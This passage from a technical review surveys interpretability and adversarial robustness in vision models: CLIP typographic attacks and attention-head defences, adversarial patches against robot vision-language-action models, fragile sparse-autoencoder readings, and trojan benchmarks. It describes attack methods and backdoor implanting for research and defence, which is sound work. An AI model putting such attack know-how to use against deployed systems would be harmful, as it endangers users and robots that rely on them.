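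*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked, without an SAE, for the parts of CLIP's image network that process written text. The network is a vision transformer, which keeps one vector for each image patch, plus an extra vector, the class token, that becomes the final description of the picture. In each layer, several attention heads copy information between these vectors. Hufe and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the object and the written word from the class token. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer, but accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly, and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

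They next added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text. Starting with the head with the largest share, they blocked heads one at a time from writing to the class token. They kept a change only if it improved accuracy on pictures with added text, and ended the search before accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by a full point. The final set of blocked heads never exceeded 10.1% of all heads. On three sets of photographs with real misleading labels, and across five sizes of CLIP, accuracy rose by 9.4 to 31.1 points. On clean ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, it changed by less than one point.

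Hufe and colleagues strengthened the causal case by adjusting how much attention these heads gave to the class token instead of the picture. The attacks weakened as that share rose and strengthened as it fell. The method also worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin cancer. Added text had reduced its accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off heads recovered up to 19.3%.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the defence, which they consider infeasible because an attacker can't compute a gradient for the choice of text. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. The defence protects only the class token. Systems such as LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model, also use the patch vectors, which still contain the text.

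### Using a dictionary to choose the heads

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each attention head and used its entries to identify which heads process text. One score, clarity, is the average similarity between the pictures that activate an entry. Pictures that activate a "cat" entry look alike, but pictures that share only some lettering do not, so a head with mostly low-clarity entries probably processes text. Another score, text attribution, measures how much of an entry's support comes from patches where the researchers added text. They then redirected all the class token's attention in the chosen heads away from the picture.

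The table gives average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an extra token to place before the class name. The last three columns give accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading text.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
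| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Text attribution, only when active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The dictionary helps less than the table suggests. Dyslexify scores 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three sets with the larger dataset that its developers used, including the best result on PAINT. Accuracy on clean pictures also falls by 2.9 points in the largest network, which the averages don't show. The version in the last row reduces such losses by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large for a clean picture.

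Liu and colleagues did not compare their method directly with Joseph and colleagues' method, but they describe the latter's reported accuracy as similar to that of Defense-Prefix. If so, switching off whole heads works better than suppressing single entries, and the results in the table support the choice of heads but are little evidence of whether each entry means what it seems to.

All three studies show that CLIP uses writing as evidence of what a picture contains. This is sensible to learn from captioned pictures on the web, where a sign or label often names the object. Writing is therefore a visible shortcut, like the anglers' fingers that helped BagNets recognise a tench.

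### Difficult pictures that nobody has attacked

The diagnosis is less clear for pictures that fool a model without any tampering. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on typographic attacks (RTA-100) and two sets of untampered pictures. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. The other set was generated from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", which a search procedure had refined until classifiers failed. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on RTA-100, at 31.6%, and on ImageNet-A, at 34.2%, so training against small perturbations did not help with these pictures.

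Jia and colleagues also used an SAE. For each entry, they plotted how often and how strongly it was active, along with its label entropy, which is higher for entries that respond to more classes. Ordinary ImageNet pictures mostly activated strong entries with high entropy, while the difficult pictures also activated many rare entries with low entropy. They conclude that difficult pictures shift the model away from its main features and activate a long tail of specialised, less reliable ones.

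The plots can't establish this, because the sets of pictures differ in other ways. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an entry's label entropy can reach log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The generated pictures cover only ten animals, so their limit is 3.3 bits even if none of them is difficult. An entry active on only two pictures can't exceed one bit. A fair test would compare equal numbers of easy and difficult pictures from the same classes, then suppress the rare entries to see whether accuracy recovers.

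The researchers masked attention heads one at a time. A few heads in CLIP had a large effect on accuracy under typographic attacks. They found no consistent set of heads for ImageNet-A or the generated pictures, and suggest that those failures are spread through the network. If they are right, suppressing a few components won't fix those failures.

### Adversarial patches in robot control

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial patches, which are attacks confined to one small area of the image. The patches disrupt robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper is the most complete example of SAE diagnosis and suppression under an optimised attack.

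They trained SAEs on ordinary runs in a simulator, then switched a patch on and off during ten new runs. For every entry in every layer under consideration, they calculated the correlation between its activity and the presence of the patch, and chose the most consistent one. A separate linear probe learned to detect the patch from the model's activations. Whenever it did so, they subtracted part of the chosen entry from every token:

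h_new = h − λ z d

where λ was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main tests. The patch appeared during three or ten short intervals in each run. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the robot completed its task, for two models called π0.5 and SmolVLA.

| | π0.5, 3 intervals | π0.5, 10 intervals | π0.5, no patch | SmolVLA, 3 intervals | SmolVLA, 10 intervals | SmolVLA, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
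| No defence | 46.8% | 26.0% | 54.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| Suppress when the probe detects a patch | 49.2% | 32.4% | 54.6% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 36.6% |
| Suppress all the time | 9.4% | 16.2% | 35.2% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The 6.4-point gain for π0.5 is probably real, but with 500 runs per condition, the gains of one or two points could easily be chance. Suppression worked much better against an unoptimised patch, a picture of a robot gripper. With ten intervals, suppression raised success from 4.4% to 33.6%.

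Horiba and colleagues also ran a control that many such studies lack, suppressing randomly chosen entries from later layers in the same way. Some of these suppressions also improved success, but none as much as suppressing the chosen entry, and others made it worse. So the correlation helped find a useful target, although part of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in almost any direction while the patch is visible.

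Suppressing the entry all the time did serious harm even without a patch, so the entry isn't specific to attacks. The SAE was trained only on ordinary runs, so its entries describe things that occur in ordinary scenes, and the patch activates one that the robot needs. The entry also accounts for only part of the damage. When the patch stayed visible for the whole run, suppression lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%, and perfect detection didn't help. The researchers optimised the patches against the undefended models, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do even more damage.

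### Fine-tuning that leaves the readings alone

Researchers can also use SAEs to find what changed in a network after training made it more robust. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer on blurred or noisy pictures. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the blur and noise were fixed corruptions, not attacks optimised against the network, so their results are not direct evidence about adversarial training with PGD.

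Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It did not help with noise, and fine-tuning on noise did not help with blur. Gao and colleagues then trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer of the original and fine-tuned networks. For each patch, they calculated the cosine similarity between the SAE's readings for the clean picture and the blurred one. The spread of similarities was nearly the same in both networks, so they suggest that the gain doesn't come from fundamentally different representations.

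Cosine similarity can miss small but important changes. Suppose 32 entries are active at equal strength and blurring switches one of them off. The similarity is still √(31/32), or 0.98, even if the classification depends on that entry. Fine-tuning could therefore protect a few decisive entries without visibly changing the distribution. The two networks could also have different features that blur disturbs to the same extent, since the measure only compares pictures within each network. Gao and colleagues did find other changes: the fine-tuned networks arrived at the correct class in earlier layers, and the one trained on blur distributed its attention differently. Attributing the gain in accuracy to individual entries would be a more sensitive test than comparing all of them at once.

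### Do the entries mean what their labels say?

Researchers usually name an entry by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Gu and colleagues tested how informative such names are. They picked 1,000 entries per dataset and, for each entry, five pairs of new pictures that the vision network represented similarly but that activated the entry very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can process images, then chose the picture in each pair with the higher activation. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

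| Evidence about the entry | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Most activating pictures | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| Those, with weakly activating and edited pictures | 69–75% | 74–76% |

Gu and colleagues made the edited pictures by raising or lowering one entry and using a decoder to turn the activations back into an image. In one case, the pictures that most activated an entry showed birds with pale tails, but the entry could equally have represented a pose or birds in flight. Raising it made the tail whiter, which showed that the entry represented the pale tail.

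These tests are deliberately hard, and the language model may have caused some of the errors. Still, a description that predicts activity 60% of the time is a poor basis for explaining a vision model's mistake. Editing also has limits, since when the researchers fed an edited picture back into the network, the intended patch entry had moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time.

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still have entries that are hard to interpret. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and dataset. One program captioned parts of each picture, and a language model used the captions to infer what an entry represented. The language model then predicted the entry's activity on other pictures, and the entry's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual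 activity. The SAEs accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Common measures of SAE quality did not correlate strongly with this score.

Some of the SAEs were hardly sparse, which limits what the low scores show. About half the entries were active at once in the plainest design, and about a fifth in the TopK design. The only design with fewer than 1% active scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect the caption rather than the entry. A small study with human participants supported the scoring method, but the comparison used two entries and 14 pictures, and the true correlation, estimated at 0.62, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

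A larger dictionary does not reliably help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE entries to concepts that people had marked in pictures, then changed those attributes to check the match. Larger dictionaries sometimes agreed less well with the changes.

The names of a sparse autoencoder's features come from natural images. In an attacked image, the perturbation may activate a feature without adding anything that fits its name, a difficulty already noted for sparse final layers.

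### A fragile dictionary or a fragile model?

Small changes to the input can easily disturb an SAE's readings. The main evidence comes from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for a single token to replace or add that would change an SAE's most active entries. Only about 20% to 30% of those entries stayed the same after the attack. When the attack tried to match the entries of an unrelated text, it could nearly double the number the two texts shared. Even replacing a word with a synonym, without searching for a harmful one, changed about 30% of the entries.

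To find out whether the model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to detect a general property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the SAE is fragile while the model is stable. But each probe tests one broad property, and the model's activations could change in many ways without affecting the probe's result.

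In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found similar instability in five families of language models. They compared the 20 most active SAE entries before and after rewording a text. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left eight or nine of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the whole text left about two. But the synonyms also changed the model's next-word prediction 21% of the time, so an accurate SAE's readings should have changed too in some of those cases.

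An SAE's dictionary can be fragile even where the network is not. Suppose an SAE keeps only its strongest entry, and two entries have nearly the same direction, (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2). For the activations (1, 0.09), their strengths are 1.000 and 0.998, so the SAE keeps the first. For (1, 0.12), they are 1.000 and 1.004, so it keeps the second. The activations moved by only 3% of their length, but the SAE's output switched to a different entry. The network's later layers receive the activations, not the SAE's output, so they may respond almost exactly as before.

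Telling the two faults apart therefore requires measuring the network as well as the SAE:

| Network's activations | Network's output | SAE's reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | The same | Different | Fragile dictionary |
| Different | Different | Different | Fragile network, perhaps read correctly |
| Different | Different | Almost the same | The SAE has missed the cause |

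Interventions can settle doubtful cases. If adding the changed entries to the clean run leaves the output the same, the change in the reading did not affect the answer. Training several SAEs on the same layer also helps, since a quirk of one dictionary is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Better training can make a dictionary somewhat more stable. Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE for GPT-2 to stay accurate on reworded text, which lowered the proven upper bound on its reconstruction error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 entries were guaranteed to survive rewording. They attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

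Nobody in these studies ran the equivalent test on a vision model, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly instead of replacing a word. That test would help to interpret the extra entries that Gorton and Lewis found in a ResNet18's last stage under PGD, because many of them may have contributed nothing to the error. Restoring the entries in groups, and repeating the count with separately trained SAEs, would show how many contributed.

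## Whether robust models are easier to interpret

A sparse autoencoder tries to make sense of a network that has already been trained. Many researchers hope that adversarial training can do some of this work in advance, by producing networks that are easier to understand as well as harder to fool. The usual summary, that robust models are more interpretable, runs together four claims:

- The gradients of robust models look meaningful to people.
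- A simple search can turn their features back into recognisable images.
- Smaller circuits inside them account for their behaviour.
- Networks designed for interpretability are more robust.

A network can satisfy one of these without satisfying the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Gradients that resemble the object

An input gradient has one number for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture, often called a saliency map. For an ordinary network, the picture usually looks like noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks matched human perception much better. They attribute this to adversarial training teaching a network to ignore tiny changes to pixels, as people do, which should push it towards the features people use.

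The paper illustrates the difference with a small mathematical model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and mean ηy. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label only about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label moves the mean of that average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy against any change smaller than 1.

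The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. The accurate classifier spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 features that are each almost uninformative, while the robust one puts all its weight on a single informative feature. This makes the robust classifier's gradient easier to read, but the classifier is less accurate on clean data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this model, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

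For photographs, early claims that robust models match human vision rested mostly on visualisations, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, warned.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed a measurable explanation. They treat real photographs, which are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Some small changes to a photograph move along this surface and give another plausible photograph, while others move off it and add only speckle. The gradient can be split in the same way into on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

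For very small random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is entirely off-manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts. The off-manifold share of the network's sensitivity is therefore

‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, the off-manifold part's share of the squared length is 16/25, or 64%, and speckle dominates the saliency map. If training reduces the off-manifold part to length 1, its share falls to 10%, and the map consists mostly of plausible changes to the picture.

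Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the off-manifold part should shrink first because a classifier needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell one real photograph from another. Reducing on-manifold sensitivity eventually lowers accuracy, whereas reducing the off-manifold part does not. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

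Their experiments fit the argument. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder. As they strengthened the training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same. With very strong training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

They also compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which small change would make a picture more probable. The resemblance was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined, so more robust networks do not always have more readable gradients. The decline begins where the network starts to ignore changes that matter, a fault called excess invariance.

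The diffusion model's gradient reflects what makes a picture realistic, and a classifier's gradient could look realistic without showing what the classifier relies on. In a more direct test of what a classifier relies on, Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. So the robust network depended more on the relevant part of the picture, at least when the irrelevant part was this easy to separate.

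### Images recovered from robust features

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the activations in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer, written R(x). They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

In an ordinary network, the search matched the target's activations closely, but the picture still looked like the source. In a robust network, the picture came to look like the target, whether the search started from random noise or a photograph, and even when the target's class was absent from the training data.

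They then searched for pictures that strongly activate a single unit. For ordinary networks, the results were often meaningless or hard to make out. For robust networks, searches from different starting images produced the same recognisable concept for a given unit, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Units in robust networks are therefore easier to name, although this doesn't establish how much each unit contributes to a particular decision.

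Despite the failure with ordinary networks, their activations may still contain information about the picture. The search also works as an adversarial attack, like the logit matching that Jacobsen and colleagues tried on a ResNet152, and adversarial training stops it from matching the target with a small change to the image. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of δ, the search could match the target in a robust network only once the limit was far larger than the one used in training.

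A trained decoder is a fairer test because it does not search for a perturbation. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to reconstruct images from activations, and it did so better from robust features than from ordinary ones. Robust features seem to hold visual information in a form that is easier to recover, and their advantage doesn't come only from blocking shortcuts in the perturbation search.

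### What a slightly robust network shares with others

Readable features in a robust network would be more useful if ordinary networks had them too. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether they do by using targeted attacks, which are designed to produce one chosen wrong label. These attacks rarely transfer between architectures. If one does, the two networks probably use similar information in a similar way.

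They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures using ResNet50 networks trained with different L2 budgets, then gave the altered pictures to other networks without adversarial training. The attacks used an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. In a separate experiment, they altered each picture so that its last-layer activations in the ResNet50 matched those of an unrelated picture, then measured how similar the two pictures' activations were in the other networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and an L2 training budget of 0 means ordinary training.

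| Network receiving the attack | Success, budget 0 | Success, budget 0.1 | Success, budget 1 | Similarity, budget 0 | Similarity, budget 0.1 | Similarity, budget 1 | Similarity, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
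| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Attacks made using a slightly robust network worked better against almost every network than attacks made using an ordinary one. Springer and colleagues conclude that the slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every network they tested, while ordinary networks share fewer features with one another. They suggest that very robust networks don't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, which would explain why the similarity falls again for very robust networks.

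This gives limited support for studying a slightly robust network to learn about ordinary ones. A similarity of 0.20 for ViT is still low, and the features that a slightly robust network lacks may be the ones that make an ordinary network easy to fool. The low overlap between ordinary networks is further evidence that non-robust features are not a fixed property of the data.

### Fewer features, but not always a smaller circuit

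A network can have readable features and still combine them in a way that is hard to follow. Researchers therefore also look for circuits, where a circuit is a subset of the network's internal connections that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether adversarial training makes circuits smaller. It used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, so the results are not direct evidence about vision.

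Elimadi continued training two copies of a trained model on the same billion tokens of text. One copy had ordinary training, while the other also trained on PGD attacks, which altered the numbers that represent each token. After this training, the attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the ordinary copy and 0.36 in the robust one.

The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Both copies got more than 99% right, so skill can't explain a difference in their circuits. A sparse autoencoder had 1,612 features active at the relevant words in the ordinary copy and 1,196 in the robust one, or 26% fewer. It also reconstructed the robust copy's activations slightly better.

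To find the circuits, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections by their estimated effect. The experiment kept the top k at their normal values and gave the rest the values they would have if the names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the normal behaviour that survives:

F(k) = (circuit score − swapped score) / (normal score − swapped score)

The score is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. If the score is +4 normally, −4 with the names swapped and +2.4 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 6.4 of the 8 logits between the swapped and normal scores, so its faithfulness is 80%. The table gives the first circuit size at which each copy reached a given level of faithfulness.

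| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy's circuit was smaller only at 90% and 95%. At 85%, the lowest level at which Elimadi counts the result as a circuit, the two circuits were the same size despite the difference in active features. Having fewer active features therefore did not reliably predict a smaller circuit. The feature count also depends on the sparse autoencoder, whose readings can be fragile.

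The advantage at high faithfulness appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text. Its size is less certain. With 1,000 connections, the robust copy reached 91% and the ordinary one 87%, so a small difference in faithfulness produces the fourfold gap at the 90% level. The robust copy reached 97% with 2,000 connections, then fell to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust copy needs 8,000 connections and the ordinary one 16,000, so the gap at that level shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

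Elimadi cites earlier work on vision by Chalasani and colleagues, who found that adversarial training concentrates a network's attributions on fewer parts of the image. The network could still process those parts through a large circuit.

A comparable vision experiment would start two classifiers from the same weights and train them on the same photographs, one of them adversarially. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the researchers would need a task that both classifiers perform equally well, with similar margins. In place of the swapped names, they would need pairs of pictures that differ in one relevant respect. For instance, they could replace a cat with a dog and leave the background unchanged. The circuit's units could be channels and the connections between them. The researchers would also have to test the robust classifier with strong attacks to rule out gradient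 masking. They would then have to repeat the circuit search on attacked pictures, since a circuit that explains how a classifier handles clean photographs may not explain its errors on attacked ones.

### Lateral inhibition

Some evidence also suggests that making networks more interpretable can make them more robust. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability research, lists many studies that made networks more robust by penalising input gradients. This effect is partly a direct result of the penalty, because a smaller gradient means that small changes to the input affect the output less. Changes to architecture are more interesting, and the survey mentions one, lateral inhibition, that improved both interpretability and robustness.

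Lateral inhibition is a term from neuroscience for an active neuron suppressing its neighbours. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras, 2024) uses a layer that does something similar. At each position, it strengthens the strongest channel and weakens the others, so a person can read the strongest channel as the feature that best matches that part of the picture.

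Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, use a fixed rule instead of competition between channels. It comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and leaving out a normalising factor, a unit's new value is

(1 − z) · Birth(m) + z · Survival(m)

Here z is the unit's own output and m is the average of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. Birth is high when m is near 5/8, and Survival is high when m is near 3/8. An isolated speck of noise has no active neighbours, so both terms are close to zero and the rule removes it. A unit on a pen stroke, with about three active neighbours, survives. Training cannot change the rule, but the other weights can adapt to it.

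In a small convolutional network trained on clean MNIST digits, the rule raised average accuracy under random noise from 76.4% to 91.7%. It also concentrated the saliency map on the digit. To check that the network really relied on the digit, Cohen and Gilmore replaced pixels with noise, either on the digit or on an equal area of background:

| Network | Accuracy, noise on digit | Accuracy, noise on background |
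|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Convolutional, with rule | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Fully connected, with rule | 85.3% | 79.8% |

In the convolutional network, the saliency map agreed with the test. The fully connected network's saliency maps were also centred on the digit, yet noise on the background did more damage than noise on the digit. Its gradient came almost entirely from the fixed rule, so the map reflected the architecture rather than what the network had learned to use. This is a reason to distrust claims about gradients that rest on how saliency maps look.

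A network can get most of the Game of Life rule's robustness to noise without its clearer saliency map. A simpler design, which mixes a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output, reached 87.2% to 90.9% accuracy under noise, nearly as high as with the rule. But its saliency per pixel was only two to three times as high on the digit as off it, about the same as in an ordinary network, whereas with the rule it was more than 13 times as high.

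These results don't establish adversarial robustness, because Cohen and Gilmore tested the network with random noise and pasted squares, not with perturbations optimised to fool it. The rule also affects gradients, so gradient masking is a serious possibility. The benefit was smaller in a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and the rule often reduces accuracy on clean images. Cohen has applied for a patent on the method.

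### Predicting how a network will fail

Räuker and colleagues argue that interpretability tools produce hypotheses rather than conclusions, and that a hypothesis should be trusted when its predictions turn out to be correct. By this standard, a recognisable gradient or feature is only the start of an explanation. Someone who understands a network's mistake should be able to reproduce it with different inputs.

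Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, developed attacks for this purpose. Ordinary perturbations look like noise, so a person learns little from them. The researchers instead changed the internal activations of an image generator so that it drew a visible patch, which they inserted into photographs. They looked for the change δ that minimises

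average of L( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target class ) + penalty

where L is the usual training loss, C is the classifier and A inserts the patch into photograph x after transformation t at location l. Because the average covers many photographs, transformations and locations, the patch can't depend on the details of one picture. The penalty discourages fine speckle. Extra terms can make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class.

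They then turned the patches into predictions:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly".
2. Generate patches that make a ResNet50 label bees as flies.
3. Look for something in the patches that resembles a real object. These patches contained coloured circles, a little like traffic lights.
4. Paste a photograph of the object into photographs of bees, and check the label.

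In one case, the network's label for a picture changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence after the researchers pasted in a photograph of a traffic light. The photograph came from elsewhere and so could not contain a hidden pattern optimised against the network, which makes this result much better evidence than a plausible description of the patch.

It is less clear how often such predictions succeed. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most of the attacks, and illustrated each attack with the six photographs out of 50 where the object most increased confidence in the target class. These examples prove that the failures exist but don't give a success rate. Pasting the same number of randomly chosen objects into all 50 photographs would show how much the patches had helped.

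The evidence for the generated patches is more systematic. Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects. Average confidence in the target class was 31%, with wide variation. When they instead digitally inserted shrunken photographs of the target class as patches, average confidence was 0.24%.

They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept, and they were working on a benchmark based on trojans, which are flaws deliberately implanted in a network. A tester might train a network to answer "fly" whenever a certain sticker appears, then give people an interpretability tool and see whether they can identify the sticker. Because the tester knows the answer, they can compare tools by how often each one helps people find it. A high score wouldn't show how well a tool finds flaws that nobody planted, since a trojan is usually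 a single strong association, while natural weaknesses may involve many faint ones.

This kind of benchmark could also test whether robust models are easier to interpret in practice. Researchers could implant the same flaws in an ordinary network and a robust one, and give people the same tools to find them. If people found more flaws in the robust network, its clearer gradients and features would have proved useful.

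### Whether the connection favours features or bugs

Some researchers see the connection between robustness and interpretability as evidence that adversarial examples exploit real features of the data rather than bugs in the network. If the fragile features are also the ones people can't recognise, a method that removes them will improve both properties. Another possible explanation is that robust training and many interpretable designs both restrict what a network can learn, and a general restriction could make it both simpler and more stable.

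Other evidence is just as ambiguous. Attacks may transfer between networks because the networks share useful features, or because they learned the same mistakes from the same data. Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy by removing useful features, or only by restricting the network. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain without predictive features.

The clearest examples of bugs are Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network but from which other networks learned nothing. Supporters of the features view point out that Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to get them, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly use features. Crawford and colleagues' results weaken this argument, since attacks limited to small changes produced a sizable share of bugs without such a term.

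Superposition complicates the argument because it can make predictive features cause errors that look like bugs. However, the way Elhage and colleagues measured superposition makes sense in their toy network but does not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Their count of features per dimension depends on the squared size of the weights. The toy network uses the same weights to compress its input and to rebuild it, so changing their scale would spoil the reconstruction. In an ordinary ReLU classifier without bias terms, doubling one layer's weights would quadruple the count without changing any label.

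Another objection comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes fragility, the narrow networks should have been less robust. Defenders answer that a narrow network need not have more superposition, because it has more layers to spread its features across. Critics reply that each narrow layer still has to carry more information per neuron. Measuring the overlap between features in both kinds of network would test the objection's assumption that narrow networks have more superposition.

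If the features view is right, ordinary vision networks rely on useful patterns that people can't recognise, so no list of familiar concepts will fully explain their decisions. Adversarial training can remove some of those patterns, but it produces a different network. To explain the original network, researchers may have to describe some features by how changing them affects the output, without ever naming what they represent.
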